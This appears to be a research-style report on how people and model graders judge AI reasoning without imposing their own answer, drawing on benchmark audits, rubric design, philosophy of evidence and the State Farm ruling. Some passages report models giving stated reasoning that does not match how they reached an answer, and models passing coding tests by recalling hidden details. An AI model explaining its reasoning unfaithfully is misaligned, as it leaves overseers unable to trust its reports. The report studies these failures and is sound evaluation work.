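# Grading AI reasoning without imposing the grader's own answer

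## What a grader of AI reasoning is asked to judge

Many AI systems write out a series of steps before giving an answer, or attach an explanation to it. Evaluators often score these stated reasons as well as the answer. A grader is any person or AI model that scores another system's output. Researchers usually call an AI grader an "LLM judge", after the large language models behind today's chatbots, though "model grader" is a plainer name.

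Model graders now do much work that people used to do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in measuring performance (as on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions), in training, where the grade becomes a reward, in labelling or generating data, and as safety guardrails that screen a deployed model's replies. Some projects use several graders at once. For *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) independently labelled the recorded reasoning and actions of AI coding agents. An adjudicator, told not to go by majority vote, then reassessed the evidence with all three sets of labels in view. People still grade too, and researchers mostly validate a model grader by how closely its scores track human ones.

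### Three questions

Someone grading a response that gives reasons may be judging whether the answer is right, whether the stated reasons support it, or whether those reasons actually produced it. Researchers call the last property faithfulness. People often confuse these questions because "the reasoning is good" could answer any of them. The rest of this report is about support, which means that the answer follows from the stated reasons and the facts of the task.

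A right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning given for it is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can score well on a benchmark by recalling an answer or following a familiar pattern, and it recommends that evaluators check separately whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests three combinations of answer and rationale. A model is asked to write a right answer with a sound rationale, a right answer with a bad rationale, or a wrong answer with a bad rationale, and then judges what it wrote. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with itself, ten models averaged 0.66 on "right for the right reason" and 0.79 on "wrong for the wrong reason". They were least consistent on "right for the wrong reason", with an average of 0.58 and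 scores ranging widely, including 1.00 for GPT-4o and −0.05 for GPT-5. A low score on this test could mean that the model failed to spot the flaw in the rationale or that it failed to write one in the first place.

Stated reasons can also support an answer without faithfully describing how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count stated reasons as faithful when they identify the causes that mattered and correctly describe how those causes led to the output. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation supports 95 but does not fully describe how the model got there.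 Faithful reasons can also be bad, since a model may reason incorrectly and describe that reasoning accurately.

In another of their examples, a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle states that the hypotenuse is 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment. The answer is right, but the steps as written do not lead to it. A careful reader can catch this from the text alone, but not the shortcut in the addition case, where nothing on the page is wrong. Barez and colleagues say that only methods that look inside the model will detect such shortcuts. This is the practical reason to treat support and faithfulness as separate questions. A grader given only the task and the response can check support but generally cannot settle faithfulness. This also limits what a good grade for reasons can mean in oversight, because a monitor can establish that a model's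 explanation is coherent without learning why the model acted as it did.

Grading instructions sometimes try to separate the answer from the reasons. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which casts the model grader as a professor of statistics, supplies a correct solution, and requests separate marks from 0 to 5 for correctness, for step-by-step explanation, and for interpretation and reasoning. Separate marks help only if the grader does not let the correctness mark decide the other two. Some criteria for judging steps depend on the final answer by design. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes coherence, which requires that earlier steps supply whatever a step relies on, from utility, which measures whether the step helps to reach the correct final answer. Measuring utility is reasonable when everyone agrees on the answer. But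 when the "correct" answer is simply the one the grader would have given, a utility score imposes that answer by penalising reasons that lead to a different one.

### Two kinds of error

A grader can mark sound work as wrong, which is a false rejection, or pass flawed work, which is a false acceptance. These errors need to be counted separately because a change that reduces one can increase the other. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions, first without and then with the reasoning behind them. The answers came from a small model, and only 23.2% were right. Without the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed wrong answers in 22.0% of all cases and rejected right ones in 2.2%. With it, false acceptances fell to 5.8% of all cases and false rejections rose to 10.2%, which is more than four in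 ten of the right answers. When the small model Qwen3-8B was the grader, seeing the reasoning instead raised false acceptances from 38.2% of all cases to 65.8%.

Whether a grader has made an error depends on what it was asked to judge. Tu and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct, so rejecting a correct answer for its flawed reasoning was a mistake, and they discuss that case at length. The same rejection would be right if the grader had been asked whether the reasoning supported the answer.

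A small example shows how a grader's own answer can produce both errors at once. Suppose that in June 2026 someone uses a company's staff table to answer the question "How many people joined last year?" The table gives 14 if "last year" means the calendar year 2025, and 9 if it means the past twelve months. Both readings have precedents. *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of database questions about hospital records, defines "last year" as the previous calendar year and uses a different query for "since 1 year ago", which counts back from the current date. *PremiseSQL* (2026) lists unclear time ranges among the ways a question can have two or more reasonable interpretations. If both readings are acceptable, a competent person could reach either 14 or 9 by sound reasoning.

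The grader would have said 9. Four responses come in.

| Response | Stated reading | Answer | Do the stated reasons support the answer? | Verdict of a grader who compares answers with its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calendar year | 14 | Yes | Reject |
| B | Calendar year | 13 | No: the count is wrong | Reject |
| C | Calendar year | 9 | No: this reading gives 14 | Pass |
| D | None | 14 | There are no reasons to check | Reject |

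The grader passes only C, whose reasons contradict its answer. Although the grader has the table right and has counted correctly, it makes one false rejection (A) and one false acceptance (C). Its rejection of B is correct only by luck. It rejected B because 13 is not 9, and would have done so even if B had counted properly. A and B get the same grade, although only B contains a mistake.

A grader who compared answers would still have this problem if it believed the answer was 14. It would pass A, but it would also pass D, which gives only a number. D may well be right on the calendar-year reading, and it should pass if the only question is whether its answer is acceptable, but it earns no credit for support. A grader who checks support would accept the calendar-year reading, recount the rows for 2025, and pass only A among these responses. It would also pass a response that stated the twelve-month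 reading and counted 9. The agreement gap is the difference, over many such pairs, between a grader's acceptance rate for responses that match its own answer and its rate for equally sound responses that don't.

None of this shows whether the reasoning is faithful. C may have run the twelve-month query and then described the wrong one, or it may have guessed. A may also have guessed and written a tidy count afterwards.

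Grading database queries raises a similar problem, except that the grader imposes a fixed reference answer instead of its own. The usual method passes a query only if its result matches that of one reference query. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rescored existing systems with a method in which one model judges whether the query answers the question, without seeing the reference, and another then uses the reference to challenge that judgement. GPT-5 scored 55.74% by matching and 88.93% by the new method. Alternative readings of the questions explain only part of the difference, because differences in output format and errors in the reference queries also contribute. The new scores still look more accurate, since the new method agreed with human experts on 91.79% of 585 labelled queries, compared with 55.90% for matching.

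### How a grader's answer gets into its verdict

A grader's view of the conclusion often affects how it judges the reasoning, even when it reads that reasoning. Few graders set out to ignore the reasoning and compare only the answers.

False rejection by this route resembles what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to think an argument invalid because its conclusion seems wrong. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion either follows from two premises or does not. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points less accurate when logic and intuition pointed in different directions. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, fell from 82.0% to 35.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 100.0% to 99.2%, so on bare syllogisms the bias had nearly vanished in the strongest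 models tested. That is encouraging, but it is obvious that a syllogism tests logic, and this is not obvious in most tasks that graders face.

False acceptance happens when a grader who already believes the conclusion fills in whatever the reasons left out. In one case from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems with several valid solutions, a model derived a conclusion from two facts but omitted the rule that connects them. A formal verifier, which checks each step mechanically, rejected the step. The model graders passed it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves. A grader who thinks the answer is 9 could do the same for response C by assuming that it meant the past twelve months.

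*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model graders with experts on students' mathematics and found that the models were lenient towards work with a plausible approach or a correct final answer. In two of the cases it examines, the grader identified the student's key error and still gave too high a mark.

### Competence comes with an answer

A grader that doesn't understand the task can't see errors in the reasoning, so choosing a grader with no opinion about the answer is a poor way to keep it from imposing its own.

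*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats a grader without a reference answer as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and passes a response if the two agree. The paper makes this assumption only for tasks with one right answer and no rubric (a written list of points to check). Let *c* be the chance that the grader's own answer is right and *k* the number of possible answers. A right response passes only when the grader is also right, so the rate of false rejection is 1 − *c*. A wrong response passes only when the grader has made the same mistake, which happens at a rate of (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if the grader's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With four options and a grader who is right 70% of the time, the grader rejects 30% of right responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are better than chance only if *c* is greater than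 1/*k*. Model graders probably accept more wrong responses than the formula predicts, because models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes.

Their measurements fit the general pattern. On five-option research mathematics problems, where guessing gets 20% right, Claude Sonnet solved 26.7%. Its grades were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.489 on a measure where random grading gives 0.5. On factual questions, it solved 56.7% and its grades scored 0.735.

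In this model, both errors shrink to zero as the grader becomes more competent, but only because each question has a single right answer. The grader of the staff table errs by treating one defensible answer as the only one. It makes no mistakes about the table itself, so being better at counting would not help it.

A grader that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it, even when there is one right answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that models that solve more problems are also better at picking the stronger of two responses, and that supplying the true answer raised every model's accuracy at this to about 95%. Yet the models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves. Evaluators of the newest models also often have no grader more accurate than the model being graded. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves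 that in this case no statistical correction for the grader's biases can cut the number of trustworthy human labels needed by more than half.

How much competence a grader of reasons needs is less clear. Chen and colleagues exclude from their model the cases where an easy local check is enough, such as checking units or one step of a supplied proof. Recounting the rows for response B is such a check, and a grader who would have answered 9 can do it as well as anyone. Tu and colleagues expect that, in general, judging a whole chain of reasoning should take more ability than judging an answer, because the grader must verify every step and the facts each one uses. Both can be true, since a long chain is rarely easy to check even though a single step often is.

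Human experts have the same difficulty. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three examiners gave the same answer to a Thai bar-exam question scores of 1, 7 and 8. The first found the direction of the answer acceptable but gave minimal credit because the reasoning omitted Section 1023/1, which the examiner considered decisive. The second thought the reasoning supported the conclusion and relied on the section implicitly without naming it. Both accepted the conclusion but disagreed about whether the candidate had justified it. An examiner who knows enough law to notice that Section 1023/1 is missing also knows enough to decide the case, and has probably settled on a decision and a way of reaching it before finishing the essay.

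## Deciding which readings of the task to accept

A grader that knows a subject cannot easily set its own answer aside, but it can decide which other answers to accept. Before seeing any output, it lists the readings of the task that a competent person could take, and notes which readings it excludes and why. It then judges each response against the reading stated in that response.

### Drawing up the list

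For the staff-table question, "How many people joined last year?", the list of readings starts with the calendar year and the past twelve months. The grader might exclude 2024, because nobody asking in June 2026 would call it last year. It might also exclude the company's financial year, unless the table or the conversation shows that the company reports that way. Each exclusion needs a reason from the task or from common usage, since reviewers sometimes invent requirements. "Joined" may also be ambiguous, because someone who left and came back within the year could count once or twice. If the table contains no such person, the answer is the same either way and the grader can leave this choice off the list.

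Software benchmarks offer a method for finding the open choices. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, look for tasks whose hidden tests require more of a bug fix than the bug report does. They have a model grader list everything the tests require and mark each requirement as settled by the report (quoting the text), settled by convention or existing code (saying which), or open. For each open requirement, the grader must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why there is none. Contrived fixes do not count as reasonable, nor do fixes that handle only the literal example in the report. Requiring this is useful for any task, because feeling that a question is ambiguous is easier than writing down a second sensible answer.

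A grader cannot find the range of readings just by having a model solve the task several times. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, studied systems that turn a plain-English question into a database query. On 55 questions with two valid readings, five attempts by the same model covered both readings in at most 14 cases, for every model tested. A single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 covered both in 34 cases when the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in court. The US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", an approach that assumes there is one correct answer. A judge would ordinarily go through the competing definitions and justify choosing one.

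A list of accepted readings can also be too long. Code and two model reviewers passed 307 of Xu and colleagues' test items as ambiguous, but two of the authors kept only 232 after checking whether a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. In most of the rejected items, the wording favoured one reading or a convention settled the meaning. For example, "between" includes both end points in SQL, the standard database language.

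The task, not a reference solution, should determine which readings to accept. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell a reviewing model to take a program's requirements only from the task prompt and not to infer them from the reference program. Aggarwal and Hu withhold the reference from their graders, although showing it changed only 5 of 138 verdicts, about as many as running the same prompt twice. But the prompt alone can be insufficient. Existing code often settles what seems ambiguous in a bug report, and Aggarwal and Hu count their graders' lack of access to that code as a weakness. The grader should therefore work from everything the system being graded could see.

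A reading can look far-fetched once a response has used it to reach an answer the grader dislikes, which is a reason to list the accepted readings before grading. This is an argument rather than a measured effect. A model grader also may not follow the list, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which model graders often replaced the prompt's interpretation of the criteria with their own.

### Three standards for the same four responses

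A grader can require a response to match one answer, reach any defensible answer, or support the answer it gives. The four responses to the staff-table question fare differently under each standard.

| Response | Must match 9 | Must match 14 | Any defensible answer (9 or 14) | Reasons must support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calendar year, 14 | Reject | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: calendar year, 13 (miscounted) | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
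| C: calendar year, 9 | Pass | Reject | Pass | Reject |
| D: 14, no reasons | Reject | Pass | Pass | Reject |

If the grader accepts any defensible answer, A passes whichever number the grader had in mind. C also passes, because 9 is a defensible answer and nobody checks how C reached it. That may be acceptable in a benchmark that scores only final answers, but it doesn't work for grading reasoning.

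A response can meet the support standard while misreading the task. If 2024 is not an accepted reading of "last year", a response that used it and counted the rows correctly would still have reasons that support its answer. A grader of reasons therefore needs to check that the reading is on the list of accepted readings and that the reasons lead from that reading to the answer.

People can be asked to judge support separately from correctness, but there is little evidence on how well they do it. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), three annotators judged 172 pairs of an interpretation and an answer, deciding whether the interpretation supported or explained the answer even if the answer was wrong. They said yes for about nine in ten pairs, with 81 to 84% agreement. Two annotators who each said yes at random nine times in ten would agree about 82% of the time, so this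 is weak evidence that people can spot a mismatch like the one in C.

### Silence, convenience and the option of asking

Many responses don't state which reading they use. Across the 204 open requests in Xu and colleagues' main test, the four models mentioned that there was a choice in only 38 to 70% of cases. When a model left out a reading, it could usually compute that reading correctly if asked for it directly, so rejecting every response that states no reading would fail a lot of competent work. The steps often reveal the reading anyway. For example, a query that selects start dates from January to December 2025 uses the calendar-year reading, and the grader can judge it on that basis. The grader has to invent a reading only when a response, like D, shows no steps.

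Not mentioning the other reading can still matter, because the user may not learn that 9 was also possible. A grader can score that omission separately, as Xu and colleagues do. They also count the opposite fault, in which a model says a choice is open when the wording settles it.

A system may also pick whichever reading is easiest. On 61 requests that involved ties or counting, when a model's main answer took one of the two readings, 76 to 91% of the time it was the one benchmark authors conventionally use. That reading also needs simpler SQL, so Xu and colleagues could not tell whether models chose it out of habit or because it was easier. A grader looking at one response cannot tell either, and does not need to, because the motive is a question of faithfulness. If the reading is on the list of accepted readings and the reasoning from it is sound, the response should pass.

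Graders can guard against convenient readings of a task by excluding the bad ones in advance. A programmer might read a bug report as asking only for the reported input to work. Aggarwal and Hu's definition of a reasonable fix rules out that reading. This exclusion matters in practice. When Aggarwal and Hu deliberately loosened tests that their graders had found fair, most of the extra passes came from five tasks. In four of those, the fixes they inspected handled the reported case but missed a related one.

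Sometimes a response should ask for clarification. When a question is underspecified, *TIPS* (2026) uses a model grader that accepts only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer. This suits questions that nobody can answer without a missing fact, such as "What is the best team in the league?" when the league is unknown. It would be too strict for the staff-table question, where a response can give both numbers in one sentence. In Xu and colleagues' simulated conversations, answering every reading took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first. Graders should probably require a question only when a response cannot cover the readings, or when acting on the wrong one would be hard to undo, as with an instruction to delete the records of everyone who joined last year.

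### Whether the same evidence can justify two conclusions

The answers 14 and 9 respond to different questions, so they do not conflict. A harder case arises when competent people agree on the question and the evidence but reach different conclusions, for example about whether a company will default on its debt. Philosophers disagree about whether both conclusions can be rational.

Richard Feldman's 2007 paper "Reasonable Religious Disagreements" defines uniqueness as the idea that a body of evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing propositions, and at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) towards each proposition. Roger White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) defends a slightly stronger version, on which there is exactly one rational attitude. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness.

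In his best-known argument, White supposes that the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally permits the opposite belief. The juror could then take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random and still end up with a belief that the evidence permits. Weighing the evidence would seem to have no advantage over taking the pill, which is absurd. In *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, Tokhadze (2022) traces White's argument to the principle that evidential support is objective, so evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for everyone. Tokhadze offers a new argument in the same style. Brueckner and Bundy's *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* (2012), however, reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail.

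In "Evidence Can Be Permissive", a reply to White, Kelly denies that evidence always singles out one rational attitude for any agent (*Online Papers*). One of his reasons, drawn from William James, is that people can weigh the aims of believing truths and avoiding errors differently, so a cautious person may suspend judgement where a bolder one believes. Kelly also finds the view he rejects more plausible for the coarse choice between belief and disbelief than for exact degrees of confidence. It is hard to see how evidence about a company's finances could make 71% confidence rational and 72% irrational. These cases are milder than White's juror case because nobody in them moves from belief to disbelief.

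*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises a different objection to permissivism. It argues that permissivists have relied on examples and cannot explain why a given case is permissive, or how permissive it is.

A grader can do much of the grading without settling whether the evidence permits only one rational conclusion. Even if it does, the grader may not know which one, so both camps have reason to check the argument before comparing its conclusion with their own. They differ about what to infer when two responses reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and neither contains a visible flaw. If uniqueness is true, at least one response contains a mistake that the grader missed. A permissivist can allow that there may be no mistake. A grader who accepts two conclusions should also be able to explain why both are acceptable and a third is not.

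### The rule for courts that review agencies

US courts have a rule for judging someone else's reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the federal road-safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It held that a reviewing court "is not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency". The agency must still examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts it found to its choice. Its decision fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by a difference of view.

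The agency lost the case. Carmakers had planned to comply mainly by installing detachable seatbelts, which the agency doubted would do much good. All nine justices faulted the agency for never explaining why it had not kept a requirement for airbags alone. They split five to four on whether it had also dismissed the seatbelts too quickly. Reviewers who share a standard can therefore still disagree about whether particular reasons meet it.

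The opinion's rule for unclear reasons is also close to the one a grader should use. A court may not supply a justification that the agency did not give, but it will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably follow the agency's path. Similarly, a grader can infer a reading from a query's dates but should not invent one for response D.

The comparison has limits. Courts defer partly because Congress gave the decision to the agency, and nobody has given an AI system similar authority over the answer. Examination law, which in some countries protects a candidate's justifiable answer, is closer to grading in this respect. Also, a court usually sends a badly explained decision back to the agency, while a grader marks the response down.

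The most important limit of *State Farm* as a model is that American law offers little support for accepting several readings of the same text. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. *State Farm* is still a good model for judging the reasons given under an accepted reading.

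### What unstated readings do to scores

When a benchmark accepts only one reading and does not state it, part of the score measures whether the system guessed the intended reading. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, where a second valid reading changed the answer, and gave them to four models. Accepting either reading, instead of only the reference query's, raised accuracy from 25% to 57%. Because they selected only such questions, the effect on the whole benchmark must be much smaller, but about one in ten of BIRD's development questions has a different answer under another reading. One question is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts joined rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55.

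Benchmark authors disagree on conventions, such as what to return when several items tie for largest or smallest. The reference answers in BIRD and Spider, another benchmark of database questions, return a single row in over 90% of these cases. For questions that Spider imported from two older datasets, they do so in only 21 of 247. Returning a single row can therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

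Missing context also makes graders less consistent. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people and models compare pairs of responses to vague queries such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some graders also saw context, such as whether the user had high blood pressure. With context, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among model graders and 3 to 5 among people, and the ranking of some pairs of models reversed. The study used 2024 models, but stronger graders would face the same problem, because anyone judging the coffee answer without context has to imagine who is asking.

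The largest body of evidence comes from coding. Benchmarks like SWE-bench give an AI agent a real software repository and a bug report, then run hidden tests on its fix. Those tests usually come from the original developers' fix and may check details missing from the report. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

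Several 2026 audits have counted such faults. OpenAI audited two benchmarks, one in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and the other in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the second benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and *CodeAssay* (2026) reports an audit of a separate benchmark.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Share at fault | Fault counted |
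|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that its o3 model did not reliably solve | 35.5% | Tests enforce one implementation |
| Same audit | Same 138 | 18.8% | Tests check functionality missing from the description |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | 23% | Tests would fail some reasonable fix |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks | 35% | Tests would fail some reasonable fix |
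| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks | 27.4% by an agent-assisted review, 34.1% by engineers | Any serious fault, including weak tests |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks | 19% | Tests require something the instruction never states |
| *CodeAssay* | 138 | 20% | Tests require behaviour the description does not state |

OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited were flawed, but this figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that the audit covered a selected subset of difficult tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and the total share is higher if some of the unaudited tasks are also flawed.

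The figures for SWE-Bench Pro differ mainly because the auditors counted different things. Dan and colleagues assign each task only one fault, which lowers the count for each fault. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if one test would reject one reasonable fix, even if most developers would have written the fix the tests expect. Their two model graders flagged 89% of 112 tasks that human auditors had found too strict, and 4% of 94 that looked fine. All 94 came from SWE-bench Verified, however, so the graders' false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

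To see whether strict tests were rejecting good work, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and then regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests pass more fixes even when the original tests were fair, so they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither grader had flagged, where 29% of 417 failed fixes passed. The gap suggests that many of the rejected fixes were sound, but 61% is an upper bound because a fix that passes may still be wrong in a part the looser test no longer checks.

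Tests with unstated requirements can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in a particular release of the software.

Dan and colleagues repaired most of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instruction. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution then wrote a fix from the new instruction, and they kept the repair only if that fix passed the hidden tests. They discarded tasks whose tests checked how the reference solution happened to work, because stating that in the instruction would have given the solution away.

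Auditors need to look for false acceptances as well as false rejections. Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks broke a requirement of the task. When *CodeAssay*'s auditors regraded 1,890 programs after their repairs, 87 went from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail.

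## Writing criteria that more than one good answer can meet

A grader can write down both acceptable answers to the staff-table question, but not every good answer to a question like whether an exhausted teacher should leave the profession. Grading those answers takes a rubric that describes what good reasoning would contain, whatever its conclusion. The rubric's wording matters because a criterion, like a hidden software test, can reject sound work by checking for a particular solution that the task never asked for.

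*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to moral reasoning. It tests AI models on 1,000 moral dilemmas, each offering a choice between two actions. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, and a second expert revised each rubric. A model grader scores each response against one criterion at a time, answering only yes or no. The grader never has to decide the dilemma, so its own view is less likely to affect the score.

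The writers sorted the criteria into five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations (39% of the criteria), explaining how those considerations bear on one another (24%), reasoning clearly (13%), helping the person decide (16%), and avoiding harmful or illegal advice (8%).

### Rules for wording

The instructions required each criterion to make a single point and to describe something most good responses would contain, not a step in one particular argument. For example, "The response identifies the problem and suggests a solution" has to become two criteria, because a grader that can only answer yes or no can't give half credit and would have to decide for itself which half matters. Reviewers merged criteria that tested the same thing, reworded vague ones, and removed any that assumed a moral claim many philosophers reject.

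The climbing dilemma shows how a rubric can credit reasons instead of a verdict. The leader of a Himalayan expedition must either press on to collect medical data or turn back because a climber named Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns 3 points for stating a clear conclusion and 3 for explaining how its reasoning justifies that conclusion. It earns more for considering the downsides of each choice, such as losing research funding if the team turns back or having to care for Alex if it goes on. A response can earn all these points whichever choice it favours. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written law answers, supports this kind of scoring because credit for bare results penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing.

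Even this rubric mistakenly gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber. The dilemma calls Alex the most reliable one, so an answer that follows its wording could lose points. Some rubrics also favor a particular verdict, because the instructions let writers specify a definite answer, mainly where the AI itself must act or where all reasonable arguments point the same way. Reviewers were asked to check that these rubrics also covered the considerations on the other side, but the expert's own answer can still affect their scores.

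In another dilemma, a therapist recommends medication to a user whose condition is worsening, and the user hesitates. The expert's criterion, "Explains that failure to take medication leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward," breaks the generality rule because many good arguments for or against the medication would not mention this. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite such criteria. The new version of this criterion is whether the response addresses the practical implications of declining, including the effect on treatment options and future care.

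The rewrite is fairer, but a response could probably pass by listing treatment options without using them. A stricter version would be "Explains how the effect of declining on later treatment bears on the decision." The table gives the likely verdicts on three responses.

| Response | Expert's criterion | GPT-5.4's rewrite | Tighter repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the medication, because refusing now narrows later options | Fail | Pass | Pass |
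| Wait a month, because other treatments will still be available | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Lists "treatment options" as a factor and never returns to it | Fail | Probably pass | Fail |

### Weights and negative criteria

*MoReBench* weights each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response earns the absolute weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative criterion it avoids. Its score is that sum divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria. In the climbing rubric, the total is 51. Two negative criteria, which penalise leaving Alex behind with a colleague and claiming that one option is universally correct, account for 6 of the 51. A blank response avoids both and scores 6/51, or about 12 out of 100.

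HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, divides a response's points by the sum of the positive weights only and raises any score below zero to zero. *MoReBench* rejects this method because it gives zero both to a response that achieves nothing and to one that achieves nothing and also does harm.

Negative criteria matter most when one error should be enough to fail an answer. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board, in which a model grader had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The grader gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a criterion naming those errors would have helped. Under *MoReBench*'s formula it would not have helped much, because a −3 in the climbing rubric lowers a response's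 score by only 6 points out of 100. An error that should fail an answer needs its own rule, such as a cap on the total score.

Weights decide the result when two good answers have different strengths. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a question about how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. Suppose the rubric gives 0.35 each to naming two options and mentioning cost, and 0.15 each to making a single choice and being brief. The longer response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, it loses by the same margin. If the rubric has no weights, the winner depends on which strengths the grader values more.

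Pan and colleagues tested whether model graders avoid naming a winner when criteria conflict. They gave models the result on each criterion and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. The instructions explicitly banned going by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. Whenever a model kept its choice after the responses swapped places, it had chosen the one that won more criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.

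Better reasoning does not, however, determine how to weigh criteria when the rubric leaves the weights out. When GPT-6.1 Sol graded full responses under a rubric that left the trade-off open, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 confirmed conflicts. Pan and colleagues recommend that the rubric's author declare a range of acceptable weights. The evaluator can then calculate whether one response wins under all of them. If none does, the evaluator has to state a further assumption or report no winner.

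*MoReBench* avoids this problem by stating its weights, but 79% of them are +2 or +3, so its score is close to a plain count of criteria met. A count favors longer responses, which have more chances to mention something on the list, so the benchmark also reports a length-adjusted score.

### Do the rubrics favour one conclusion?

The *MoReBench* team ran a direct test on 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote weak, medium and strong arguments for a randomly chosen side of each dilemma, and five others wrote strong arguments for the opposite side. The scores distinguished the three levels of quality. The two sets of strong arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

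That is encouraging, but the test could miss the bias that matters here, which is a rubric favouring the side its author preferred. Because the researchers chose sides at random, each set would contain roughly as many favoured arguments as unfavoured ones, and the two averages would come out about equal even if every rubric were biased this way. For a stronger test, researchers could ask each rubric's author which side they preferred, then compare the scores of the two arguments within each dilemma.

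Two experts agreed fairly well on whether responses met the criteria (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance), but the grader adds its own errors. The team chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76 out of 100 against the experts' labels on a measure that counts yes and no verdicts equally. GPT-5 scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much.

### The 2026 reanalysis

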